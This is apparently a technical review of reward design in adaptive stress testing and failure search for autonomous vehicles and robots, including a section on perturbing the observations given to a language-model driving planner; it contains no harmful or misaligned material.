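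If the reward uses miss distance without a constant penalty, a near miss can score higher than a failure. Lee and colleagues give a failure a fixed reward $R_E \ge 0$ and any other episode the negative of its miss distance, $-d$. They require the difference between the two to be sufficiently large. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, note that $R_E$ is generally zero. The difference is then $d$, which is tiny for a near miss. A near miss with a log-probability of −6 and a miss distance of 0.5 scores −6.5, higher than the late cut-in's −10. Either a larger $R_E$ or a constant penalty on harmless episodes fixes this.

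### How a very large penalty can still matter

When we compare single trajectories, as we have so far, any penalty above the threshold selects the same one. But reinforcement learning maximises the average total reward over many episodes, and an agent that chooses disturbances partly at random will sometimes miss the intended crash.

Suppose an agent aiming for the late cut-in misses in 10% of episodes, while one aiming for the close-following crash misses in 1%. If a miss is as probable as the intended crash, their average totals are

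$$-10 - 0.10\,\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad -14 - 0.01\,\alpha.$$

The late cut-in has the better average only when $\alpha$ is below about 44. At $\alpha = 100$ it averages −20, compared with −15 for the less likely crash, so training favours the less likely crash because it is easier to cause reliably. Warner and colleagues saw a related trade-off on their truck, where a small penalty produced fewer but more likely failures.

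Testers can reduce this effect by saving the best trajectory found during the whole search, whatever the agent finally learns to do, as Lee and colleagues do in their tree search. Some of the effect remains because the agent still spends most of its simulations near the crashes that training favours.

### Scoring failures as well

An end-of-episode score changes the aim as soon as it applies to failures too. Corso and colleagues set out both versions for searches that minimise a cost. With a failure threshold of zero and a safety measure $c(\mathbf{x})$, such as robustness, one version is

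$$c'(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if there is no failure} \\ -p(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if there is a failure.} \end{cases}$$

Here the safety measure only guides the search. The search minimizes an objective that is zero or more for harmless episodes and negative for any failure with nonzero probability, so there is no penalty to tune. The most probable failure has the lowest value.

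The other version adds the two quantities everywhere:

$$c'(\mathbf{x}) = c(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda\, p(\mathbf{x}).$$

Corso and colleagues say that this achieves a similar goal and may be easier to optimise. But it also rewards larger violations of the requirement. For example, a failure with robustness −1 and probability 0.004 scores better than one with robustness −2 and probability 0.0001 only if $\lambda$ is above about 256. Whole trajectories usually have far smaller probabilities than these, so unless $\lambda$ is enormous, the search is close to a worst-case search.

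Moss and colleagues added severity on purpose. They tested software that predicts an airliner's path from a list of waypoints, and their agent chose the waypoints and the winds. A failure occurred when the length of a turn in the predicted path differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's radius and angle. Their miss distance was

$$d = 100 \,\log\!\left(\frac{10 \text{ feet}}{\text{largest error in feet}}\right),$$

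which becomes negative once the error passes 10 feet. A harmless flight scored $\log p - d$, and a failure scored 100 times that quantity.

The factor of 100 in $d$, chosen to keep the likelihood from dominating, puts a huge weight on severity. An error ten times as large lowers $d$ by 230, enough to make up for a trajectory that is $10^{100}$ times less likely.

The other factor of 100, meant as a bonus for failures, raises the score only when $\log p - d$ is positive. A failure with a log-probability of −200 and an error of 20 feet has a value of about −131 before the multiplication and −13,100 after it. That is far below the score of a similar flight with no failure, so the printed formula penalizes mild failures.

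The search still found 4,394 failures in 5,000 runs, compared with 5 for random sampling. Moss and colleagues warn that their reward may not suit other problems.

### A score at every step

A per-step heuristic applies to failures and harmless episodes alike, so it can reorder the failures. Suppose $h$ measures the car's distance from the truck. Over the whole episode, these penalties add up to 12 for the late cut-in, in which the car stays away for most of the time, and only 4 for the close-following crash. Their totals depend on the weight $\eta$:

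| Weight $\eta$ | Late cut-in | Close-following crash | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −14 | Late cut-in |
| 0.25 | −13 | −15 | Late cut-in |
| 0.5 | −16 | −16 | Level |
| 1 | −22 | −18 | Close-following crash |

Above a weight of 0.5, the agent prefers a crash that is 55 times less likely. The tester may have added the distance term only to speed up training, and nothing in the output shows that the search is no longer looking for the most likely failure. One check is to rescore all the failures found, using only their log-probabilities. This ranks those failures correctly, but it cannot recover more likely ones that the agent never tried.

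A per-step bonus can also affect how long an episode lasts. The Dynasto reward that Humeniuk and colleagues use favours delaying the crash. An agent that follows the tested car dangerously closely for 30 steps before a valid crash can earn about 60 points without discounting, twice as much as one that crashes at once.

Researchers sometimes change the search's aim deliberately. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) replaces the likelihood term with a measure of how differently two robots act in the same crowd, to find situations that show people which robot is better. In a study with 40 participants, people picked the better robot of a pair 95% of the time after watching these situations, compared with 54% after watching randomly generated ones. The reward doesn't favour likely situations, so the search results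 are weak evidence of what the robots will usually encounter.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a kind of per-step score that leaves the optimum unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known faults in hand-made rewards to scores that lack this form. To build a safe score, the tester assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and rewards the change in potential from one state to the next:

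$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are added up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Only the start and the end of the episode affect the total. If the potential is minus the gap between the vehicles, each step pays the number of metres by which the gap shrank, and charges for any metres by which it grew. Here are two invented routes to a collision, scored in three ways:

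| Gap at each step (m) | Penalty equal to the gap | Reward for closing the gap, no charge for widening it | Reward for every change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 8, 3, 0 | −25 | 14 | 14 |
| 14, 10, 12, 5, 0 | −41 | 16 | 14 |

The plain penalty favours the direct route. Rewarding only progress favours the route on which the car backs away, because the agent is rewarded twice for covering the same two metres. Only the potential-based reward is equal for the routes, so the choice between them depends on the likelihood term.

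Agents can exploit one-sided rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

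The result also holds when the simulator is random. Klassen's slides show that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original, may make the agent learn a worse policy. Such a reward may be harmless in a particular simulator, but the tester has no general guarantee of that.

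### The potential where an episode stops

The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ must be chosen carefully in failure search because episodes can end in many different states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a nonzero potential in the final state can change the best policy. In his example, an agent should choose an end state with a reward of 100 over one with no reward. If the first state has a potential of 10 and the second has 1,000, the agent chooses the second whenever the discount factor is above about 0.1.

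The same can happen with crashes. Suppose the potential is a danger score that ends at 3 for the late cut-in and 8 for the close-following crash. Apart from the shared starting value, their totals become −7 and −6, so the less likely crash gets the higher total. To prevent this, Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The final step then subtracts any score that built up on the way to the crash.

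If the potential is minus the gap, it is zero at the end of every collision episode, so the failures keep their order. An episode that runs out of time keeps a penalty equal to its final gap. This has the same effect on the total as an end-of-episode distance heuristic with $\beta = 1$, but the agent receives the information at each step rather than only at the end. If the tester measures distance between the centres of the vehicles, the distance at impact may differ between a side impact and a rear-end crash, and the potential has to be reset.

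The ideal potential would be the best total reward still obtainable from each state. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy, since the agent would not need to look ahead. In failure search, knowing this potential would mean knowing the most likely way to fail from every state, which is what the tester is trying to find. Distance is a rough substitute. A poor potential does not change the optimum, but it can slow the search or leave it stuck at a different local optimum.

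### Searching without a distance score

Koren and Kochenderfer tested whether better exploration could replace the heuristic. They compared deep reinforcement learning and tree search with *go-explore*, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, in the crosswalk scene described earlier.

Go-explore keeps a pool of points that earlier episodes reached. In each new episode it picks one, replays the recorded disturbances to return there, and then applies random disturbances. It favours points with high estimated value or that it has rarely tried. The original version identified points by the state of the game. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used the timestep and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so the simulator could remain a black box.

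| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance heuristic | On | Off | Off |
| Pedestrian's start, from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Timesteps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Found failures | None found | None found |
| Tree search | Found failures | Found failures | None found |
| Go-explore | Found failures | Found failures | Found failures |

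In the easy scenario, deep reinforcement learning found the likeliest failures and go-explore found the least likely. In the medium scenario, tree search found likelier failures than go-explore. Go-explore's advantage was that it still worked when the number of steps doubled.

Koren and Kochenderfer conclude that deep reinforcement learning quickly loses its ability to find failures without a heuristic. That may well be true, but the experiment does not isolate the heuristic, because the pedestrian's starting position changed too. From 4 metres away, the average disturbance already causes a collision, so the likelihood term leads the agent straight to it. From 6 metres, a collision requires unlikely disturbances. Running the medium scenario with the heuristic on would have separated the two effects. (The paper also gives two values for the heuristic's weight, 1,000 in a table and −10,000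 in the text.)

The settings may have put deep reinforcement learning at a further disadvantage. Tree search and go-explore sampled disturbances uniformly during exploration, so the likelihood term did not discourage unusual ones then. The neural network had no bonus for varied behaviour. Each method also ran for only 100 iterations, so one that found no failures might have found some with more training.

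The comparison between the medium and hard scenarios is cleaner because only the timestep and the number of steps changed. It supports the claim that tree search performs worse on longer sequences.

### Improving a known failure

Koren and Kochenderfer then applied the *backward algorithm*, described earlier, which trains from the end of a known crash back to its start, to every failure found. The resulting failures were more likely in all three scenarios. In the easy scenario, the results from tree search and deep reinforcement learning came very close to the best possible score of 0. Go-explore's result improved a lot but remained worse than deep reinforcement learning's result on its own.

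Some of the gain may come from extra simulation, because the backward algorithm used batches ten times as large as the original searches did. It also needs a failure to start from, so it could not improve on deep reinforcement learning in the medium and hard scenarios, where that search had found none.

A known failure can guide a search without adding any term to the reward. Koren and colleagues later used this to carry crashes from a crude simulator to a detailed one. Besides the timestep test described earlier, they tried several other differences between simulators:

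| What the crude simulator simplified | Crude steps | Detailed steps with the backward algorithm | Detailed steps for a direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded all values to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| Left out the filter that smooths the car's measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Left out the laser-based perception system | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

In the rounding and filter tests, the two stages together took more steps than a direct search, so the method saves time only if crude steps are much faster than detailed ones, as they often are. On DriveSim, NVIDIA's industrial simulator, 4,060 detailed steps took 10 hours. The failures found by the two-stage method were also more likely than those from direct search wherever the study compared the two.

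Some crashes in a crude simulator happen only because of its simplifications. The algorithm abandons a demonstration if it moves the starting point back five times in a row without causing a failure. The abandoned attempt usually takes little computation because training starts with short episodes.

Koren and colleagues also acknowledge that starting from failures found in the crude simulator could make it harder to find any failures in the detailed simulator that have no close counterpart in the crude one. They consider this acceptable when the goal is to find one likely and instructive failure, but say it could be a critical flaw when the goal is to estimate the total probability of failure.

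## Danger scores in place of likelihood: critical states judged by the policy or by people

Heuristic rewards are usually used alongside a likelihood term. Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced that term with a danger score because they had no usable probabilities for the joint behaviour of eight cars. They describe the aim as "worse case or risk sensitive failures".

They presented the study in 2021, two years before posting it. It tests a simulated driver on a straight three-lane highway with 40 vehicles. The driver is a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each available action and picks the one with the highest estimate. They trained it to drive fast without colliding. At each timestep, a tree search chooses the actions of the eight nearest cars.

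Their three rewards keep the bare AST reward's zero for a crash and infinite penalty for running out of time. At every other step, a danger score $d(s)$ replaces the log-probability, and only this score differs between them:

- The *distance reward* uses the gap to the nearest car ahead in the same lane.
- The *action-value reward* uses the driver's own estimates of how much its next action matters.
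- The *classifier reward* uses a network trained on people's judgements of danger, blended with the distance.

### Critical states according to the policy

The action-value reward borrows an idea that Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) developed in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* to help people decide how far to trust a robot. Most of the time, they argue, a robot's next action hardly affects the outcome. In a few *critical states* it matters a great deal, for example when the car ahead slams on its brakes. They measure this by

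$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the policy's estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. A state is critical if the best action beats the average one by more than some threshold. Du and Driggs-Campbell skip the threshold and use $C(s)$ itself as the step reward.

They also explain why it may be a poor guide to danger. These invented action values illustrate their argument:

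| Situation | Keep speed | Accelerate | Brake | Left | Right | $C(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Cars ahead and on both sides, at a safe distance | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Crash now unavoidable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The boxed-in car is driving safely, but it gets a high score because changing lanes would cause a crash. Because no action can save the doomed car, it scores no higher than the car on the open road.

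More accurate estimates would not solve this. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) define *true criticality* as the reward an agent can expect to lose if random actions replace its own for a set number of steps. They treat action-value gaps as a quick substitute that can miss critical situations and flag harmless ones. But random actions barely reduce a doomed car's expected reward, so its true criticality is also close to zero. Both quantities measure how much the next decision matters, not how much danger the car is in. The value of the best action, which is 20, 20 and 1 in the table, would be a better measure of danger there.

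Any score of this kind still depends on the driver's own estimates. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that does not treat a red light as critical. A person who looks through the car's critical states can notice that red lights are missing and decline to ride in it. An automated search has no one to notice the omission, and it gets little reward in states where the driver underestimates the stakes, which are probably some of the most useful states to test. The tester also needs access to the action values, so the method no longer treats the driver as a black box.

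The size of the gap has no fixed meaning either, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary, as *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out. Doubling the driver's training reward doubles every gap without changing the best behaviour. A tester can still rank one driver's failures by their scores, but cannot use the raw scores to compare two drivers.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried the same formula on robot arms in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*. When a robot picked up a hammer, the gap peaked during contact but failed to flag the moment just before the grasp, when a small misalignment can ruin the task. For their own measure, SCRIM, they train an adversary to add small errors to the robot's actions and estimate how much the worst of these errors would raise the risk of failure.

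They used each measure to decide which moments of a demonstration the robot should practise most. Over four simulated tasks, the robots then succeeded 61.5% of the time with SCRIM, 48.5% with no weighting, and 46.0% with the action-value gap. The gap did slightly worse than no weighting mainly because of one task, inserting a peg.

SCRIM would handle the boxed-in car, at least for a driver that steers continuously, because swerving into the next lane is not a small error. It would not help with the doomed car, because it compares outcomes with and without an error, and that car crashes either way.

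### Danger according to people

Du and Driggs-Campbell concluded that a danger score should also reflect how an onlooker would judge the surroundings. They had people label simulated states as dangerous or not. The states came from random simulations and from searches with the distance reward, which supplied more of the dangerous ones. They then balanced the number of states with each label and trained a classifier. Its inputs are the driver's action, the actions of the eight controlled cars, and the positions and velocities of the five nearest vehicles.

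The classifier is a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Running it several times on the same state gives several predictions of the probability of danger. If $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma^2$ their variance, the step reward is

$$d(s) = (1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the distance to the car ahead and $\beta$ brings the classifier's score to a similar size. The more the predictions disagree, the more the distance counts.

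Suppose that $\beta$ is 30, the car ahead is 20 metres away and the network runs four times:

| Four predictions | $\mu$ | $\sigma^2$ | Classifier's part | Distance's part | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 23.76 | 0.20 | 23.96 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 12.60 | 3.20 | 15.80 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 11.25 | 5.00 | 16.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 15.00 | 0 | 15.00 |

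The blend protects less against a bad classifier than it seems to. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the classifier keeps at least three quarters of the weight even when its predictions disagree as much as possible. It keeps all of the weight when it always predicts 0.5, although that prediction doesn't indicate whether the state is dangerous. Multiplying the variance by four would at least give the distance all of the weight when the predictions disagree as much as possible.

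The sign of the distance is also a problem. As printed, both the distance reward and the blend increase with the gap to the car ahead, even though a larger gap is less dangerous. The general AST formula subtracts its per-step heuristic, so the code probably subtracted the gap too. With that sign, the second row would be 9.40 instead of 15.80.

### What the searches found

Du and Driggs-Campbell compared the failures by the share of timesteps in each that violated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal driving rules described earlier. This is a reasonable outside check, since none of the rewards contains the RSS formula. If anything, it should favour the distance reward, because following too closely violates RSS.

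The action-value reward raised the share of unsafe steps only slightly. The distribution still had two peaks, in about the same places as under the distance reward.

The classifier reward did better from both starting configurations tested. In one, the median share of unsafe steps rose from 21% to 32%. The highest share in any failure also rose in both configurations.

When people labelled the states in the failures, the classifier search again did better. This is weaker evidence because the classifier was trained to predict such labels and, as the study acknowledges, the search optimised for them directly.

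The human-labelled shares also varied more, meaning that some crashes followed a long stretch of danger and others a short one. Du and Driggs-Campbell take this as a sign of more diverse failures, but a crash after ten steps of tailgating is the same kind of failure as a crash after thirty. To count kinds of failure, a tester has to compare what happened in each crash. Humeniuk and colleagues did this in Dynasto by turning each crash into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouping similar sequences.

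The study also describes one typical failure from each search:

| Reward | What the tested car did wrong |
|---|---|
| Distance | Followed too closely at high speed, and changed lane too close to the car ahead |
| Action-value | Made three unsafe lane changes, two of which forced another car to brake abruptly |
| Classifier | Followed too closely and cut off other cars, with smaller gaps and higher speeds |

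These are single examples, so they cannot show how the searches differ in general. They do involve bad driving by the tested car itself, which is what an engineer would want to see.

### Accumulated danger is not the worst case

For any trajectory that ends in a crash, the total reward is the sum of the danger scores along the way. The crash itself adds zero, regardless of its severity. At about 24 points per dangerous step, a trajectory in which a car tailgates for 30 steps and then touches a bumper gets a total reward of about 720, while one with a violent crash after five dangerous steps gets about 120.

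The search would therefore be more accurately called a search for the most sustained danger before a crash. It is not a worst-case search, because it does not maximise the severity of the outcome. Nor is it risk-sensitive in the sense of CVaR or entropic risk, because those summarise a probability distribution over losses and this reward contains no probabilities.

Like the Dynasto reward, the action-value and classifier rewards favour delaying the crash, because the action-value gap and the classifier's part of the blend are never negative.

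Delaying a crash could by itself raise the share of unsafe steps. If an episode starts with ten safe steps, increasing the number of unsafe steps that follow from five to twenty raises the share from 33% to 67%. The study does not report episode lengths, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 21% to 32% came from longer run-ups to the same crashes.

If the code did subtract the distance, the distance reward instead encouraged early crashes, since each additional step lowered the total reward. In that case, the comparison changed both the danger score and the incentive to delay. The action-value reward also encouraged delay but gained little, which suggests that delay is not the whole explanation. But that result appears to come from a different starting configuration than the 21% and 32% medians.

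The most important omission is likelihood. The reward does not discourage eight neighbouring cars from moving in ways that real drivers never would, and the study does not report how plausible the resulting traffic was. Even without a full probability model, it could have compared the neighbours' rates of braking and lane changing with those in ordinary traffic. RSS helps determine whether the tested car was to blame, but a crash can be that car's fault and still happen only in an absurd situation.

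The evidence also comes from one policy in one simulator. I think it supports the fairly modest claim that a classifier trained on human labels can steer a search towards longer or more frequent dangerous driving than a simple distance score can.

### Stress testing a language model that drives

A later study from the same university uses the same highway simulator with a language model as the driver. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) freeze the simulation at one moment and change the description of the scene that the model receives, without altering the other cars.

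The tree search has nine possible changes: requesting a cautious or an aggressive driving style, removing any of four kinds of sensor reading, removing the worked examples, adding noise, and shuffling the order of the details. There are 240 settings with one driving style at a time and at least one kind of sensor reading left. The search queries the model five times at each new setting.

The search then scores how undesirable the five answers are. One score is their entropy, which is zero if all five agree and grows as they spread over more actions. Another is a similar measure of diversity, and the last is the negative of the average driving reward that the chosen actions earn. The step reward is the *change* in this score:

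$$r_k = U(s_{k+1}) - U(s_k).$$

This removes the incentive to accumulate danger. The intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so without discounting the total equals the undesirability of the final setting, regardless of how many changes led to it.

Entropy also has a weakness, because it is 0 whenever all the answers agree, even on a dangerous action. Suppose all five answers are "keep speed" at first. Removing the speed reading splits them three to two between accelerating and braking, and then adding noise makes all five "accelerate". On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.42 and falls back to 0. If accelerating causes a crash, the search loses 0.42 points for finding it. The driving-reward score would catch this case, but the tester needs a good estimate of that reward.

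Chakraborty and colleagues searched 20 scenes for each of three small open models. This table gives the share of visited settings in which the five answers included more than two different actions, with diversity as the score:

| Search | Llama 3.2 3B | Dolphin 3.0 8B | Qwen 3.0 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 60% | 52% | 24% |
| About a quarter, up to seven changes deep | 63% | 51% | 20% |
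| About a quarter, up to five changes deep | 61% | 49% | 20% |

The large differences between models are useful to anyone choosing one. The study also concludes that the partial searches are efficient because their results match those of the full search. I'm less convinced by this, because I'd expect a random quarter of the settings to give about the same shares. A search that concentrated on unstable settings should have found a higher share of them.

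The study also used the search results to predict when a model would become unstable in new scenes. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the predictions scored between 45% and 88%, depending on the model and the search. The search still doesn't account for likelihood, since it treats the loss of every sensor equally. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest penalising the removal of sensors that rarely fail.

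Researchers disagree about whether a low or a high spread of actions marks a critical state. Huang and colleagues look for a low spread, because they trained their policies to act randomly wherever the choice of action doesn't matter. *DiVeR* (2026), a method for robots that follow language instructions, looks for a high spread among the robot's candidate actions, which cluster while the arm moves through free space and scatter just before a grasp. Each reading can be right for its own policies, so a tester has to know how a policy was trained before using its spread of actions as a danger score.

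### Letting another model judge the danger

Collecting labels from people is slow, so newer systems get them from a model. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that two crashes with the same loss can expose quite different weaknesses. Their system marks the moments when a driving policy is uncertain, changes its controls abruptly or relies on irrelevant parts of the image. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, then labels each stretch of driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and explains why. A language model uses the explanation to write new scenarios for training the policy.

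Do and colleagues also exclude scenarios in which no policy could avoid the crash. This addresses a weakness of the highway study, where an unavoidable crash could earn as much reward as an avoidable one.

After retraining, four driving policies completed between 86% and 93% of the test scenarios on average without an infraction, up from between 22% and 37%. Policies retrained with the best competing generator completed between 58% and 70%. The test set pooled scenarios from all the generators compared, so each method was tested partly on its own kind of scenario. The results measure how useful the scenarios are for training, which is only indirect evidence that the model's danger labels are right.

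*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives some reason to doubt such labels. It examines a simpler score, which compares a camera image with captions describing safety and danger, and finds that the score depends mainly on how closely the image resembles the scene in the captions. This became clear when the study matched moments before collisions with others that had similar hazard geometry but no contact, and varied the captions and the camera view. Across the 130 collisions alone, the safety score had fallen for about twenty steps before contact, as it would if it detected danger.

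This does not show that the SPHINX critic has the same flaw, since it is a different kind of model with more information. But the same check would be worth running on any learned danger score, including the highway classifier, because a classifier trained on crowded, dangerous scenes might learn to recognise crowding instead of danger.

Other recent methods use a danger score but also account for plausibility. *AuthSim* (2025) rewards an attacking car according to whether it is in a danger, boundary or safety zone around the tested car, and uses recorded human driving to keep the attacker's behaviour realistic. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) trains a predictor of severe failures on many easy-to-run tests and a few tests of the real target. It then chooses realistic scenarios that the predictor rates as severe and that differ from those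 already tried. Across tasks for self-driving cars, robot arms and four-legged robots, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods did.

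## How the design of a reward narrows the failures found

A danger score affects which kinds of failure a search finds, as well as how it ranks them. The *scope* of a search is the set of failure modes it can return in practice, given its reward, optimiser, filters and number of simulations. If a search reaches some mode only once in a million runs and the tester can run only 4,000, that mode is outside its scope, even if the search tries some disturbances at random and so could in theory reach any failure.

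A search can find a narrower range of failures because the reward measures only one kind of danger, because the optimiser keeps returning to the first failure it found, or because a filter for fault or plausibility discards whole classes of crash. Testers may then not notice the missing failures if they judge the results by a measure close to the reward.

### Dangers that the score does not measure

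Du and Driggs-Campbell's distance reward uses headway, the gap to the nearest car ahead in the same lane. Suppose the tested car has 40 metres of clear road in front of it and starts to move into a car beside it. The headway stays at 40 metres until the two cars touch, so the reward gives the search no sign that a crash is near.

This would matter for the drivers in Dynasto. Humeniuk and colleagues describe five main crash patterns, and in only one of them, failing to brake for a slowing car, does the gap ahead shrink steadily. In the others, the tested car:

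- changes lane into a neighbouring car
- cuts in front of a car that then hits it from behind
- copies the other car's lane change too closely
- moves to avoid the other car and then turns into it.

Adding a sideways distance to the score may not be enough. Dynasto's reward uses a sideways distance when the cars are in different lanes, but it depends on the sideways speed of the agent's car, not the tested car's. If the agent's car holds its lane, the safe distance is about 2.2 metres between the cars' centres, little more than one car's width. (This assumes that the formula should add its 2-metre minimum at the end. As printed, the minimum is in a denominator.) The reward therefore stays at zero until just before the tested car swerves into its neighbour. Dynasto still found such crashes, presumably because its 30-point bonus rewards them once the agent causes one by chance.

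The definition of failure can be too narrow in the same way. Li and colleagues describe a car that merges into a main road at constant speed, ignoring the traffic. From many starting positions it merges without a collision, so a test that counts only collisions misses the careless driving.

### Repeating the first success

A search that starts from known failures may simply find them again. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DreamTest*, using a simulated car that steers by camera. Each search could run 50 tests and used the same learned predictor of failure. A search that picked the most promising of 3,000 fresh road layouts found 12.2 new failures on average. A genetic algorithm that started from recorded failures found only 3.8, because it used many of its tests to repeat them.

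Starting from known failures can help. On a parking task, the genetic algorithm, which starts from them, found 10.1 new failures, while testing fresh layouts found 6.6. But the standard for "new" is weak, since a test counts as new if any of its settings differs from a recorded failure's after rounding to four decimal places.

A search can also repeat itself without such a head start. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, made an early attempt to fix this in AST. They complained that the standard reward led to crashes the car could not have avoided and to the same kind of crash over and over, and they tried a separate remedy for each problem.

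For the repetition, they used a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. The cars approach a crosswalk at 11.1 and 12.5 metres per second, with the faster one 17 metres behind, while a pedestrian steps out from each side. A failure occurs when the lead car comes too close to a pedestrian or the second car comes too close to the first. Monte Carlo tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned its 25 best failures:

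| Type of failure | Standard reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

In the failures found with the standard reward, the lead car had typically stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. An engineer can't use 25 versions of this failure to improve the driving policy. The other two types of failure both point to possible faults in the policy.

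The counts come from a single comparison and may understate how many types of failure the standard search found. The search returned only the 25 failures with the highest total reward, so it could have found other types that scored too low to be listed. Keeping the best few failures of each type would have prevented such omissions without changing the reward.

### How the dissimilarity reward works

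The dissimilarity reward pays a bonus for a failure whose path differs from those already found. Corso and colleagues divide each path into $n$ consecutive segments and take the centre $c^i$ of each one. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching centres:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert.$$

A failure then receives a constant $\gamma$ times its average dissimilarity from the best failures found so far, instead of the standard zero. The rest of the reward, including the penalty for unlikely disturbances, stays the same, so a large $\gamma$ lets an unusual path outrank a much more probable one.

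The measure compares where things moved, regardless of why they collided. Suppose a pedestrian walks into the front door of a stopped car. In another episode, the pedestrian starts 2 metres further along the road and walks into the rear door. The pedestrian's two paths are 2 metres apart throughout, so the second crash earns a bonus although its cause is the same. This may be why the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures.

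The dissimilarity measure can also miss real differences, such as speed. If two cars follow the same lane to the same point of impact, one at a steady 5 metres per second and the other at a steady 15, their dissimilarity is close to zero, because the measure divides both paths into the same number of segments, which removes the difference in speed.

Averaging dissimilarity over all earlier failures can also reward repeats. Suppose the search has found 24 identical failures and then finds one whose path is 10 metres away, for an average dissimilarity of 10. An exact copy of that new failure still gets $(24 \times 10 + 0)/25 = 9.6$. If the bonus depended on the distance to the *nearest* earlier failure, the copy would get nothing.

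### Filters that remove whole classes of crash

The other remedy in the 2019 study changed what counts as a failure. At every timestep, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal rules described earlier, classifies the car's response as proper or improper. Corso and colleagues write $f_{\text{imp}}$ for the share of improper timesteps, and count a collision only if this share exceeds a threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$:

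$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision and } f_{\text{imp}} > f_{\text{crit}} \\ -\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}} & \text{if time runs out first} \\ -M(x) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance. As printed, the end-of-episode penalty grows with improper driving, which would steer the search away from it. The standard reward subtracts a distance there, and the sign apparently stayed the same when $f_{\text{imp}}$ took its place.

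The experiment used one car and one pedestrian. For each reward, Corso and colleagues trained an agent by deep reinforcement learning, drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from it and kept those that ended in a collision. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the standard reward. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the episode.

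For example, a search using the standard reward found a pedestrian walking into the side of a car that was slowing down, whereas a search using the RSS reward found sensor errors that caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it.

The filter also removes some crashes that an engineer might want to see. In this version of RSS, the car's duty depends on which became unsafe last, the distance along the road or the sideways distance. If it was the sideways distance, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards the pedestrian. A car that could have braked but drove straight on is then blameless, so the search gets no reward for finding the crash.

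Dynasto's filter has a similar gap. It discards a crash if, at any moment in the episode, the agent's car accelerated while behind the tested car in the same lane. Suppose the tested car cuts in too closely and the agent's car, which was speeding up, hits it. The rule labels this crash invalid even though the tested car made the dangerous move. As written, the rule would also discard a later crash in the same episode that had nothing to do with the acceleration.

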